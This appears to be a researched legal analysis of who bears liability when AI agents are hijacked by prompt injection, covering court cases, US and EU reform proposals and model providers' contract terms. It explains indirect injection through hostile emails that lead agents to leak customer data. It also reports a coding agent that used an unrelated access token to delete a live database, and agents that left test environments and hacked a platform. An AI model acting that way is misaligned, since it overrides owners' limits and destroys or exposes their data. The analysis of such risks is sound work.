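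Under the Restatement (Third), component suppliers are liable only if the component itself is defective, or if they substantially participated in integrating it into a product and the integration made that product defective. A provider that only sells access to a general model has a strong defence when the software firm gives the agent too many permissions. The defence weakens if the provider's engineers helped to design the agent. This could discourage providers from supporting customers closely, which is good for security.

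These doctrines mainly concern physical harm. Under the economic loss rule, someone who suffers only a financial loss usually can't recover it in tort (the law of civil wrongs) and must rely on a contract. The rule blocks most of the retailer's claims against the model provider, with which it may have no contract. It can also block claims by individuals whose data leaked, though not everywhere. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves had taken data on about 62,000 employees of a medical centre and used it to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's supreme court let the employees sue for their financial losses because the employer had its own duty to take reasonable care in collecting and storing their data. The lamp customer would probably have to rely on a similar argument.

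### What courts have decided about chatbots

No court seems to have decided yet who must pay after a prompt injection, and in June 2026 PYMNTS still described responsibility for harm that AI agents cause consumers as a wide-open question. The closest decisions concern chatbots that made errors without being attacked.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt consulted the chatbot, which told him that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy did not allow refunds after travel, and it refused his request. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and found negligent misrepresentation,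 because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal found that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision binds no other court, but few judges are likely to accept that a chatbot is a separate entity. The decision is less helpful on unfixable weaknesses because the tribunal found a lack of reasonable care, and a retailer that had taken every sensible precaution against hostile emails could argue that its case is different.

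*Garcia v. Character Technologies* included a claim against a company further up the supply chain. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as a component manufacturer, because Garcia alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The ruling did not decide whether the claims were true, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. It at least shows that a court can apply the component rule to a language model. A prompt injection claim would fit the judge's distinction fairly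 well, because it concerns an agent's design, specifically how the agent separates commands from data and what it can do.

Two German courts took different views of AI search summaries within days of each other. The Munich case began with a search for a publisher's name and the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview described the publisher as known for dubious practices and subscription traps. The publisher and its subsidiary argued that Google's AI had mixed in information about unrelated companies. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, the court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims or face fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. It held Google directly responsible and denied it the protection that EU law gives to companies that only host or find other people's content.

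According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the Munich court reasoned that Google's AI Overviews use their own words and contain claims found in no source, and that treating them as search results would leave victims without a remedy. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the theory of liability as unusual, though the falsehood was ordinary. Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) that it intends to appeal.

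On 1 June a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims about AI search summaries, reasoning that users understand that these summarize other people's websites and that the operator only supplies the technical framework. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) finds the Berlin view closer to traditional internet law, though the Berlin and Munich courts also applied different laws. If an attacker planted text on a web page that made an AI summary defame someone, the Munich reasoning would probably make the operator responsible, while the Berlin reasoning might not. But the Munich order only stops the statements. Under German law, a victim can usually obtain such an order without proving fault, but generally has to prove fault to get damages.

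AI agents have caused serious losses without leading to a court judgment. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, ran into a credential problem in April 2026. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. No attacker was involved. The Product Liability Directive would not have helped PocketOS because it does not cover business losses. In the US, the economic loss rule would probably limit the company to claims under its contracts with its suppliers.

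### The FTC chair on agents as tools

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act without waiting for a victim to sue. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, its chair, Andrew Ferguson, objected to describing AI agents as independent actors. He said nobody would ask what to do about a tool "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it". Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, quotes Ferguson's view that "audit trails tell the real story" and expects companies to need detailed records of who authorised a task and within what limits. According to Hennis, Ferguson added that the records in supposed cases of runaway AI showed systems carrying out instructions someone had given them, and suggested that the FTC's powers over undisclosed data breaches could reach AI developers.

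These conference remarks are not a rule, and they don't fit a hijacked agent neatly. The person who tells the retailer's agent to send out a stranger's address is the attacker, so tracing responsibility to whoever gave the instruction leads to someone nobody can find. Hennis concludes that liability follows control, which works better here because the retailer and the software firm decided what the agent could reach. But their control over permissions doesn't make the model provider responsible for a model that obeys strangers, and Ferguson's remarks leave the provider's responsibility open.

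In 2024, Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, opposed the agency's settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. He argued that the FTC shouldn't penalise a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool. The FTC set the settlement aside in 2025. A user who jailbreaks a model resembles a customer who uses Rytr to write fake reviews, so the FTC might well treat the user as the wrongdoer.

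The agency has since become more active. Zweifel-Keegan reports that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR over agents that operated outside their test environments, after OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Hacking law may be a poor substitute. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified to a Senate subcommittee that the main US hacking statute requires intentional access, which is hard to attribute to a company whose agent strays. In a prompt injection, only the attacker has that intent, not the companies whose software carried out the attack.

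The FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The lamp customer couldn't have avoided a leak from software they had never heard of. A successful case still might not compensate them, because in 2021 the Supreme Court stopped the FTC from going straight to federal court to recover consumers' money under its main statute, as it had been doing.

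## Proposals to change software and AI liability

Reformers have tried for decades to make American software companies pay for more of the harm their products cause. Recent AI bills draw on that debate, though some would reduce developers' liability. Most proposals assume that a careful company could have fixed the flaw, so they are hard to apply to a flaw that nobody can fix.

### How software makers have avoided paying

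American courts hear claims when bad code physically injures someone. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) cites cases about a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart and a chip that stalled a truck in an intersection. But most software can cause only financial loss, and the economic loss rule usually blocks claims for that. The rule varies by state. When customers sued the retailer Target over a data breach, a federal judge found that the rule did not clearly bar their claims in six of the eleven states reviewed.

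Contracts are the other obstacle, because vendors' licences disclaim warranties and limit liability. Musser finds that courts routinely enforce these terms even when the customer had no chance to negotiate. The newsletter Hyperdimensional points out that makers of physical goods once relied on similar disclaimers, until courts rejected them.

One reason for caution about removing these protections is that every customer receives the same code, so one flaw can harm all of them at once. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world and caused about $10 billion in losses. Musser wrote in Lawfare that the damage from such an update can exceed a company's annual revenue within hours. A model provider is similarly exposed if one hostile email works on thousands of agents.

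### The 2023 plan to shift liability

In March 2023 the Biden administration published a National Cybersecurity Strategy that proposed making software companies liable for insecure products. The Federalist Society's *Liability in the Digital Ecosystem* (2023) quotes the strategy's aim of placing responsibility on those "best positioned to reduce risk". The administration wanted legislation to stop companies with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. In return, a safe harbour would protect companies that "securely develop and maintain" their products, according to Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers*.

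This safe harbour would have suited model providers because it depended on a company's practices rather than on whether its product could be made secure. A provider that followed good practice could have been protected against claims over prompt injection.

Congress did not pass the legislation, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes the Trump administration's cyber strategy of March 2026 as a departure from the plan to shift liability towards developers. The strategy promises to "address liability", but Cybersecurity Dive reports that the phrase comes from a passage about reducing companies' compliance burdens, so it probably doesn't mean that software makers will pay more. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026), the administration had already reversed an effort to impose stricter security requirements on the government's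 software suppliers.

### Dempsey's floor and safe harbour

In *Standards for Software Liability*, Jim Dempsey, a policy adviser at Stanford, sets out in detail what a liability law could look like. He argues that the law should start with the product's features and consider the development process only when deciding who qualifies for a safe harbour. Pell and Dempsey went through the three parts of the proposal in a 2024 podcast.

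The first part of Dempsey's proposal is a floor, a list of perhaps a few dozen features well known to be dangerous, such as default passwords. A company that ships one of them would be almost automatically liable for the resulting harm. Dempsey compares the list to technical standards for physical goods, such as the rule that a lawnmower's blade must stop within three seconds. For flaws not on the list, courts would apply the design-defect test from product liability and consider whether a reasonable alternative design existed. A safe harbour would protect developers that had followed sound practices but still missed a hard-to-detect flaw.

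*On Software Liabilities* (Schneier, 2024) welcomes the proposal and notes that courts already divide liability among several parties after car accidents and food poisoning. Others doubt that it would work. Resilient Cyber's *Software* quotes Jeff Williams, who helped create a well-known list of web security risks and who objects that every type of vulnerability has both obvious and "insanely complex" instances. R Street Institute's *Software liability* quotes Pugh, a former legislative counsel, who fears that people would exploit a new liability regime for financial gain.

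### Where an unfixable flaw would fall

Prompt injection doesn't fit well into the categories in Dempsey's *The MAGA Case for Software Liability* (2025), because it is easy to find and impossible to remove. Dempsey's floor would make vendors to the government liable for a common weakness if a technique existed that could have eliminated it. Prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, does not meet that condition. It doesn't clearly belong in the safe harbour either, because Dempsey describes the safe harbour as covering unexpected flaws, and every company in the retailer's chain expects hostile emails.

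As under current American law, the remaining test, for design defects, would create the greatest liability risk for a software firm that gave its agent needless access and a provider whose model was less robust than its rivals'.

A legislature could add agents to the floor by adapting Dempsey's approach to older programming languages. Languages such as C let small coding errors expose a computer's memory to attackers, and rewriting all the existing code is impractical. Dempsey therefore recommends sandboxing, which confines software so that its inevitable flaws can't cause wider damage. An equivalent rule for agents might require that any agent that reads strangers' messages be unable to send them other customers' data. A software firm could comply with that rule, and a court could check whether it had.

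In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up, proposed making the final assemblers of software liable for incidents that exploit "known and unpatched vulnerabilities". Prompt injection is a known vulnerability that nobody can patch, so under a literal reading the assembler would have to pay for every successful injection indefinitely. If "unpatched" implies that a patch exists, the assembler would not be liable for any of them.

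More basically, Musser questions whether attacks of this kind exploit a "vulnerability" at all. The word normally implies that the attacker bypassed a formal security constraint. An attacker bypasses no such constraint by putting a few pieces of tape on a stop sign so that a self-driving car reads it as a speed limit. The same could be said of a hostile email that the agent was supposed to read.

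Musser thinks that reformers should stop tying liability to vulnerabilities. Under most of their proposals, CrowdStrike would owe nothing because no attacker was involved. Linkos, a Ukrainian company, could be liable for the NotPetya attack of 2017, although it could hardly have stopped the Russian-backed hackers who hid malware in its software. Musser would instead treat software development like a profession. Developers would owe a duty of care only to customers with whom they have a direct or nearly direct contractual relationship. The software firm would be liable to the retailer for careless design, whether or not an attacker was involved. Whoever suffers a loss that careful work can't prevent would still bear it, and the lamp customer would gain no claim against the firm or the model provider.

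### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems nationwide. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, claimants could sue developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or selling an unreasonably dangerous product. The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury and emotional distress, so it would cover many losses that the economic loss rule now excludes.

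Deployers would count as developers only if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Even then, they could ask the court to dismiss them if the developer was available and solvent, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. If the retailer merely accepted the wide access that the software firm had set up, it would probably not have modified or misused anything. The bill would therefore move most of the loss to the software firm, and possibly to the model provider if a court found the model itself defective.

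The bill would also make unenforceable some contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. The committee's summary mentions contracts with consumers and between developers and deployers, but not contracts between two developers. If courts treated both the software firm and the model provider as developers, the firm could lose its liability cap against the retailer while the provider kept its cap against the firm. A small firm could then owe the retailer more than it could recover from the provider.

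The Senate Judiciary Committee lists supporters including the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which focuses mainly on harm to children. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. Barnes & Thornburg also questions whether it is fair for the bill to cover harm that occurred before its passage. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill's status as introduced.

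### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed nearly the opposite in June 2025. Her bill, the *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors that its AI product made while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, was using it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a description of the model and its testing, publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and tell professionals about known limitations and failure modes. The immunity would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct.

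In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, Senator Lummis's office argues that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. This argument is reasonable for mistakes a professional can check, such as an invented court case. It is weaker for prompt injection, because an accountant may know that hidden text in an invoice can hijack an agent and still have no way of seeing it.

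It is also unclear whether a hijacked agent makes an "error" as the bill defines it. The term covers output that is false, misleading, fabricated, deceptive or incomplete in a foreseeably harmful way. If the accountant's agent sends a client's real bank details to an attacker, the output is accurate. The developer would have to rely on the other half of the definition, which covers a failure to do something that the product represents itself as able to do, and argue that this included handling client data safely.

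The disclosure conditions are more useful. A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering "a new and material failure mode". If it missed that deadline, it could lose its immunity for later harm that the delay caused. A buyer would learn more from this than from the minimum information the EU requires of model providers. But if prompt injection counts as a single failure mode, one general warning might satisfy the requirement for years.

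The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*. Even if it passed, it would not affect the retailer, because a shop answering complaints about parcels is not a licensed professional serving clients.

### State laws and bills

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would protect developers of the most capable models from liability for "critical harms". Fortune (2026) reports that these are harms that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and that the protection would also cover cases where AI helped someone create or use a weapon of mass destruction. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must meet requirements for safety protocols and transparency reports. According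 to BillTrack50, a developer could also comply by agreeing to be bound by EU safety rules or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

This bill mainly concerns jailbreaks, not injections. If someone jailbroke a model and used it to help build a weapon, the victims might have no claim against a provider that had followed its published protocol. OpenAI supports the bill. Anthropic opposes it, and its representative Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". PPC Land reported that the bill had reached a Senate committee by April 2026, with a committee deadline of 24 April. The bill would not apply to the retailer's leak, which involves neither mass injury nor property damage on that scale.

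A California law already in force, Assembly Bill 316, takes the opposite approach. Since January 2026, it has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still raise other defences, including causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. After a prompt injection, the retailer therefore couldn't blame its agent for acting alone, but it could still blame the attacker or its software firm. The law rules out the argument Air Canada tried with its chatbot, but it doesn't settle how the companies should share the loss.

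Other states have considered both increasing and reducing developers' liability. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, from 2025, would have made developers of advanced models strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the model, such as the lamp customer. California's Senate Bill 813, from the same year, would have given developers a defence against some injury claims if an approved private body had certified their model. Neither became law that year. Texas enacted a statute that offers a defence to companies that find their own violations through adversarial testing, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the statute, so victims cannot use it to get compensation.

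The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, published a model bill in July that would go further than any of these. It would make developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, strictly liable and let victims sue individually or in class actions. It would also void contracts that make anyone else indemnify such a developer. The institute justifies the bill by the danger of mass catastrophe, but strict liability would matter most in ordinary cases if the bill also covered them.

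### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, so these state experiments may not last. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI rules that, PYMNTS reported, covered liability as well as design and documentation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The two federal liability bills are narrower. The RISE Act would override state claims only where a developer qualified for immunity, and the AI LEAD Act would do so only where state law conflicts with it, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

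A White House proposal could affect liability for prompt injection much more. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) explains that in March 2026 the administration advised against state laws that hold developers liable for what third parties do illegally with their models. That position fits jailbreaks fairly well, since the user is the wrongdoer. But an attacker who sends an email containing malicious instructions is also a third party acting unlawfully, so a broad reading would protect the model provider after almost every injection. EU product liability law, by contrast, doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability merely because a third party contributed to the damage. A narrower American rule could protect providers only when the wrongdoer was their own customer or user.

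Two drafts followed in Congress. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed pre-empting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes the proposal as freezing state laws about AI development in exchange for twice-yearly audits of the leading laboratories. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected. Such a freeze would probably not affect ordinary negligence claims, since negligence law is not specific to AI, but it might suspend special liability rules for developers.

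*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to combine a federal duty of care for AI companies with pre-emption of state AI laws. If only a federal agency could enforce that duty, victims might lose a state claim without gaining a federal one. A House Democrat has also circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

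### The directive that the EU dropped

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to accompany the revised Product Liability Directive. It would have left the basic rules on fault to each country but made fault-based claims easier to prove. Judges could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Judges could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that a company's breach of a relevant duty of care caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

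The directive might have helped the lamp customer sue the software firm or the model provider, which the GDPR may not cover. But the customer would still have had to show that one of them was at fault, and so would have borne any loss that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

The European Parliament had asked for stricter rules in a 2020 resolution, which proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a July 2025 study by the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, again recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator for victims to sue. Victims would avoid a dispute among four companies, and the operator could recover from the others afterwards. Neither proposal would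 help the retailer's customers if "high-risk" had the same meaning as in the AI Act, because a support agent would not qualify.

### The retailer's loss under three schemes

Suppose a hostile email gets the retailer's agent to expose the whole customer database, at a cost of €4 million, and the agent had access it didn't need. Suppose the same thing also happens to the company with the fraud agent, which had to search every order to do its job. Dempsey's design, the AI LEAD Act and the Future of Life Institute's model bill would divide these losses differently. This comparison assumes that the model bill covers data leaks and that the AI model is a frontier model.

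| Who would probably pay the €4 million | Retailer's agent, with needless access | Fraud agent, with necessary access |
|---|---|---|
| Dempsey's design | Software firm, less a share if the retailer had insisted on wide access | The company using the agent, unless a reasonable alternative design existed |
| AI LEAD Act | Software firm, and perhaps the model provider | Those who suffered the loss, unless a court found the agent or model defective |
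| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Model provider | Model provider |

In the retailer's case, Dempsey's design and the AI LEAD Act would both put pressure on the software firm, which could have narrowed the agent's access for €20,000. Under the model bill, the provider would pay first even though it couldn't have narrowed the access, and it couldn't use a contract to make the retailer or the firm indemnify it. The bill leaves existing claims in place, so the customers could also sue the software firm, and the provider might try to recover a share from the firm under state law.

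The model bill seems better for the fraud agent. Improving the model would cost the provider less than giving up the agent would cost the company, and strict liability would make the provider pay for the loss even if it had been careful. Under the other two schemes, the company or its customers would bear the loss unless someone had sold a defective product.

Both schemes also depend on the software firm being able to pay. If it had only €100,000 in assets, as in the earlier example, and the 2 million customers could recover from nobody else, they would get five cents each.

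## What vendor terms say

The law leaves most of a company's own losses to its contracts, so what the software firm can recover from the model provider after an injection depends mainly on terms the provider wrote. A small firm usually accepts these terms by clicking a button or using the service.

### The terms side by side

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, supplement its main business agreement. According to ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of companies' terms, the current version of that agreement dates from 1 January 2026, still has a twelve-month cap and still excludes indirect damages. The other details of the agreement below come from the May 2025 version. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* date from June 2025, according to ConductAtlas. Google Cloud's rules on AI agents are in its service-specific terms.

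| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Service matches its documentation; otherwise "as is" | "As is" | Warns that output may be inaccurate; previews "as is" |
| Agent's actions | Customer responsible | Customer responsible for all activity under its account | Customer "solely responsible" |
| Cap on most claims | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
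| Outside the cap | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Indemnities | Includes fraud, and death or injury through negligence |
| Claims the provider covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Preview features | No liability | At most $1,000 | At most $25,000 |
| Other companies' tools | Customer's own risk | Not responsible | No liability |

AWS and Microsoft, the two other large cloud suppliers, have long used a similar structure. Their standard customer agreements cap liability at about twelve months' payments for the service concerned, and both promise to cover some copyright claims over AI output. None of the five vendors makes a comparable promise for prompt injection in its standard terms.

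### Responsibility for a hijacked agent

A clause in Google Cloud's terms makes the customer solely responsible for whatever an agent does, for deciding which data and systems it may access, and for supervising it in live use. The clause has no exception for an agent that an outsider has hijacked.

OpenAI's wording leaves a little more room for argument. Under its terms, users of Dots and "related agentic features" decide what access and instructions to give an agent, and are responsible for the actions it takes and the content it shares "on your behalf". A customer could argue that an agent obeying an attacker is not acting on the customer's behalf. OpenAI would presumably reply that the agent used access the customer had granted.

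Anthropic's Commercial Terms contain no clause about agents. They require the customer to judge whether outputs suit its purpose, including whether a person should review them, and hold the customer responsible for all activity under its account. OpenAI has a similar rule, which covers the activities of end users who reach its models through the customer's application. If the sender of a hostile email counts as an end user of the support agent, the software firm has accepted responsibility for the attacker's conduct. Holding the firm responsible makes some sense for a jailbreak, but not for an indirect injection by someone who has no account with the firm.

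Like AWS's page on Bedrock, these clauses make the customer responsible for the model's obedience to strangers as well as for the agent's permissions.

### What the providers do promise

OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. This warranty is less useful against prompt injection if the documentation describes the weakness, because a model that obeys a hostile email is then behaving as the documentation warned. If OpenAI added attack success rates to the documentation, a model that performed far worse than those figures might breach the warranty.

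The companies' security commitments mostly concern their own systems. OpenAI promises to follow a set of security measures and to give customers its auditors' latest report once a year on request. If it materially weakens those measures, a customer has five business days after the change to terminate the agreement. Anthropic treats customers' inputs and outputs as confidential and must protect them with at least reasonable care. These promises would matter if someone broke into the provider's servers. In the retailer's case, nobody breaks in and the servers work as intended, but the agent sends a stranger's address out through an email tool that the software firm connected.

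A firm that wants to measure the weakness itself should also check whether the vendor's terms allow it. OpenAI forbids customers from bypassing its "protective measures or safety mitigations", and a firm that attacks its own agent as a test could seem to be doing that. Google Cloud lets customers run benchmark tests and publish them if others can replicate the results, but forbids using prompts to extract parts of a model, such as its training data. Written permission from the vendor would settle whether a test is allowed.

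### Indemnities in both directions

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a named kind of claim. The three providers' indemnities would help the software firm if a publisher sued because the agent had copied the publisher's text into a reply, but not if the lamp customer sued over a leaked address.

Even the copyright cover has conditions. Google Cloud covers only unmodified output from listed, paid services, and the cover does not apply if the customer has switched off filters or source citations. Its terms also state that an agent's actions are not "Generated Output", so this cover excludes them. OpenAI's cover for output excludes text that the customer has modified or used with other companies' products, and Anthropic has a similar exclusion for combinations. An agent that connects a model to a shop's database and email system is almost by definition a combination,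 so a cautious firm would check how much of the cover still applies.

When a copyright claim qualifies for cover, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic applies its liability cap to it, so both are evidently willing to bear some large and uncertain losses. Two differences may explain why they chose copyright and not prompt injection. Only the provider knows what it trained the model on, and the harm from an injection depends heavily on which databases the customer has connected, which matter little to a copyright claim. However, the model's susceptibility to injection comes from training, just as its copied sentences do.

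The customer also indemnifies the provider. Under OpenAI's agreement, the customer must cover third-party claims related to its applications or content. If the lamp customer sued OpenAI over the retailer's agent, OpenAI could ask the software firm to pay for OpenAI's defence and any damages. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to their inputs, and the hostile email is probably an input because the software firm's code submitted it to the model.

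Since the caps don't apply to indemnities on either side, a software firm that can recover at most a year's fees from its provider could owe the provider an unlimited amount. However, Anthropic's customers don't have to pay to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of the agreement or violation of the law, and courts often want explicit wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence. The clause still matters to a firm with €100,000 in assets. OpenAI omits it from the version of its terms for US government buyers, approved on 30 April 2026, so the company can evidently do without it.

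### What twelve months' fees would cover

Suppose the software firm pays the model provider €5,000 a month, so a cap of twelve months' fees is €60,000. If the retailer's agent exposes the whole customer database, at a cost of €4 million, the cap is 1.5% of the loss.

To recover even that amount, the firm must show that the provider breached a duty and that the terms allow recovery for its kind of loss. If it fails on either point, it recovers nothing. None of the promises above clearly covers a model that obeys an email. All three providers also exclude indirect damages, and lawyers could dispute whether the cost of notifying and compensating 2 million customers is direct, because the agent's reply caused it, or indirect, because it depends on what the customers and regulators did next. Anthropic lists lost profits, goodwill and data among the excluded losses. "Lost data" more naturally means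 deleted records than leaked ones, but Anthropic could argue that it covers both.

OpenAI's exceptions don't change this much. If OpenAI fails to follow its own security measures, customers can claim indirect damages, but its total liability still can't exceed twelve months' payments. Only gross negligence or wilful misconduct would remove the cap from a claim like the retailer's, and it would be hard to accuse a provider of either if it had tested and retrained its model as its competitors do.

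### The second contract

The retailer's own claim is against the software firm, whose contract probably caps liability too. Suppose the retailer pays the firm €2,000 a month under a contract with the same twelve-month limit. It can then recover at most €24,000, or 0.6% of its loss. The firm could try to recover that €24,000 from the provider, since it is well below the provider's €60,000 cap. The provider's higher cap doesn't help the retailer, because the firm's lower cap applies first.

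The outcome is worse if the firm serves 20 shops and the same email works on all of them. If each shop claims its full €24,000, the firm owes €480,000. The provider's cap covers all claims under the firm's agreement together, so the firm can recover at most €60,000 from the provider. With that and its own €100,000, it could pay each shop €8,000, which is 0.2% of a €4 million loss, and would then be bankrupt. The shops would still owe their customers whatever data protection law requires.

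Buying a model through a cloud platform can add another gap. Suppose the software firm uses Anthropic's model on Google's cloud. Google Cloud disclaims all liability for models it offers under separate terms, such as other companies' models and open ones. Anthropic disclaims responsibility for the cloud platforms that host its models in its *Service Specific Terms*. If the platform's filter misses a hostile email and the model then obeys it, each company can blame the part the other supplied.

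When a customer buys Google Cloud through a reseller, Google excludes its liability to the extent that the customer has "claimed" damages from the reseller for the same event. Because the wording is "claimed" rather than "recovered", a customer that first claimed against a reseller with no money might weaken its claim against Google.

### Previews and connectors

AI companies often release new agent features as previews or betas. Anthropic, for example, launched computer use, in which a model operates a graphical interface, as a beta in 2024. The ordinary liability caps don't apply to such features. Anthropic limits its liability for betas to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less, and OpenAI's agreement excludes liability for them entirely. Customers therefore have the least protection when they use new tools, which attackers have had less time to probe in public.

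Google Cloud's liability limit for previews is higher, at $25,000 or the ordinary cap, whichever is lower. But its data processing terms usually don't apply to previews, and it tells customers not to use them for personal data. The retailer therefore can't use previews, because its support emails are full of names and addresses.

Connectors raise a similar problem. Third-party apps let ChatGPT exchange data with other services, and OpenAI tells users that they use these apps at their own risk and should enable only those they know and trust. This is sensible advice for avoiding malicious apps, but it does little when a trustworthy app delivers malicious content, such as an email, which is how indirect injections usually arrive.

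### Warnings outside the contract

The providers' contracts are broadly consistent with their public statements. OpenAI has said that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and its terms don't promise a solution. Neither its Service Terms nor Anthropic's Commercial Terms mentions prompt injection by name, so a customer who reads only the contract would learn who bears the risk but not that it includes prompt injection.

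OpenAI has described continually retraining its models against new attacks, and Anthropic publishes how often attacks on its models succeed. But OpenAI's Service Terms and Anthropic's Commercial Terms don't commit either company to keep retraining, to stay below any attack success rate, or to tell customers when a new model does worse. A customer who chose a model for its published robustness has probably relied on information that isn't part of the contract.

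The contracts also rely on supervision, which the providers' own evidence suggests may be unreliable. OpenAI requires oversight "appropriate to the task", including review of an agent's actions and communications. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. A customer who reviewed every action as carefully as those testers would probably satisfy OpenAI's clause and still miss most attacks.

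A public warning about a weakness helps the provider in a dispute with a business customer, since the customer accepted the terms knowing of the weakness, but it weakens the provider's development-risk defence against a claim by an injured person in Europe.

### The case for low caps

Providers can argue that low liability caps keep prices down. If the retailer keeps wide access and uses the better model, its expected loss is €0.38 million a year. In the earlier example it paid €3,000 a year for the model, so a provider that covered the loss would have to charge more than a hundred times as much. A shop with narrow access has an expected loss of about €20 and would object to paying a share of the retailer's loss through higher prices.

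The provider also can't see which kind of shop it is serving, because the software firm's code sets the permissions. One malicious email can work on many agents at once, so without a cap on liability, the provider could face all the resulting claims in the same week. Anthropic's terms describe the limits as an "essential basis of the bargain", which is probably true for a product this cheap.

But the same cap applies when the provider has neglected the part it controls. Suppose the provider had to pay €60,000 whenever an attacker got into the retailer's database. It would expect to pay about €38,000 a year with the weaker model and €5,700 with the better one, so improving the model would save it about €32,000. The improvement would prevent more than €2.1 million in expected losses, so the provider would get only 1.5% of that benefit. Customers could make up the difference by paying more for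 robust models, but only if they can tell which models are robust.

The argument about unseen uses is also weaker than it was. For models that Anthropic designates as "Covered Models", customers agree to let it retain and review inputs and outputs, even when they use the model through a cloud platform. Anthropic does this for safety, not to set prices. The data wouldn't show everything an agent can reach, but they would show a good deal, including which tools the customer's code offers to the model.

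One possible compromise would follow the copyright indemnities, which cover customers only if they keep the filters on. A provider could similarly cover losses from injections for customers whose agents can't reach other people's records. This would be cheap for the provider, because those customers lose little. It wouldn't help the company with the fraud agent, which can't meet the condition or improve the model and would benefit most if the provider also stood to lose money.

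### Where the law overrides the terms

The providers limit their liability only as far as the law allows, and that limit depends on which law governs the contract. Under Anthropic's terms, Irish law governs contracts with customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and disputes go to arbitration in Dublin. Irish law lets businesses agree to exclude most implied promises about a service. California law governs contracts with all other customers, and under it a company can't limit its liability for harm that it causes wilfully. Selling a model with a weakness that the company has described in public would hardly count as causing harm wilfully.

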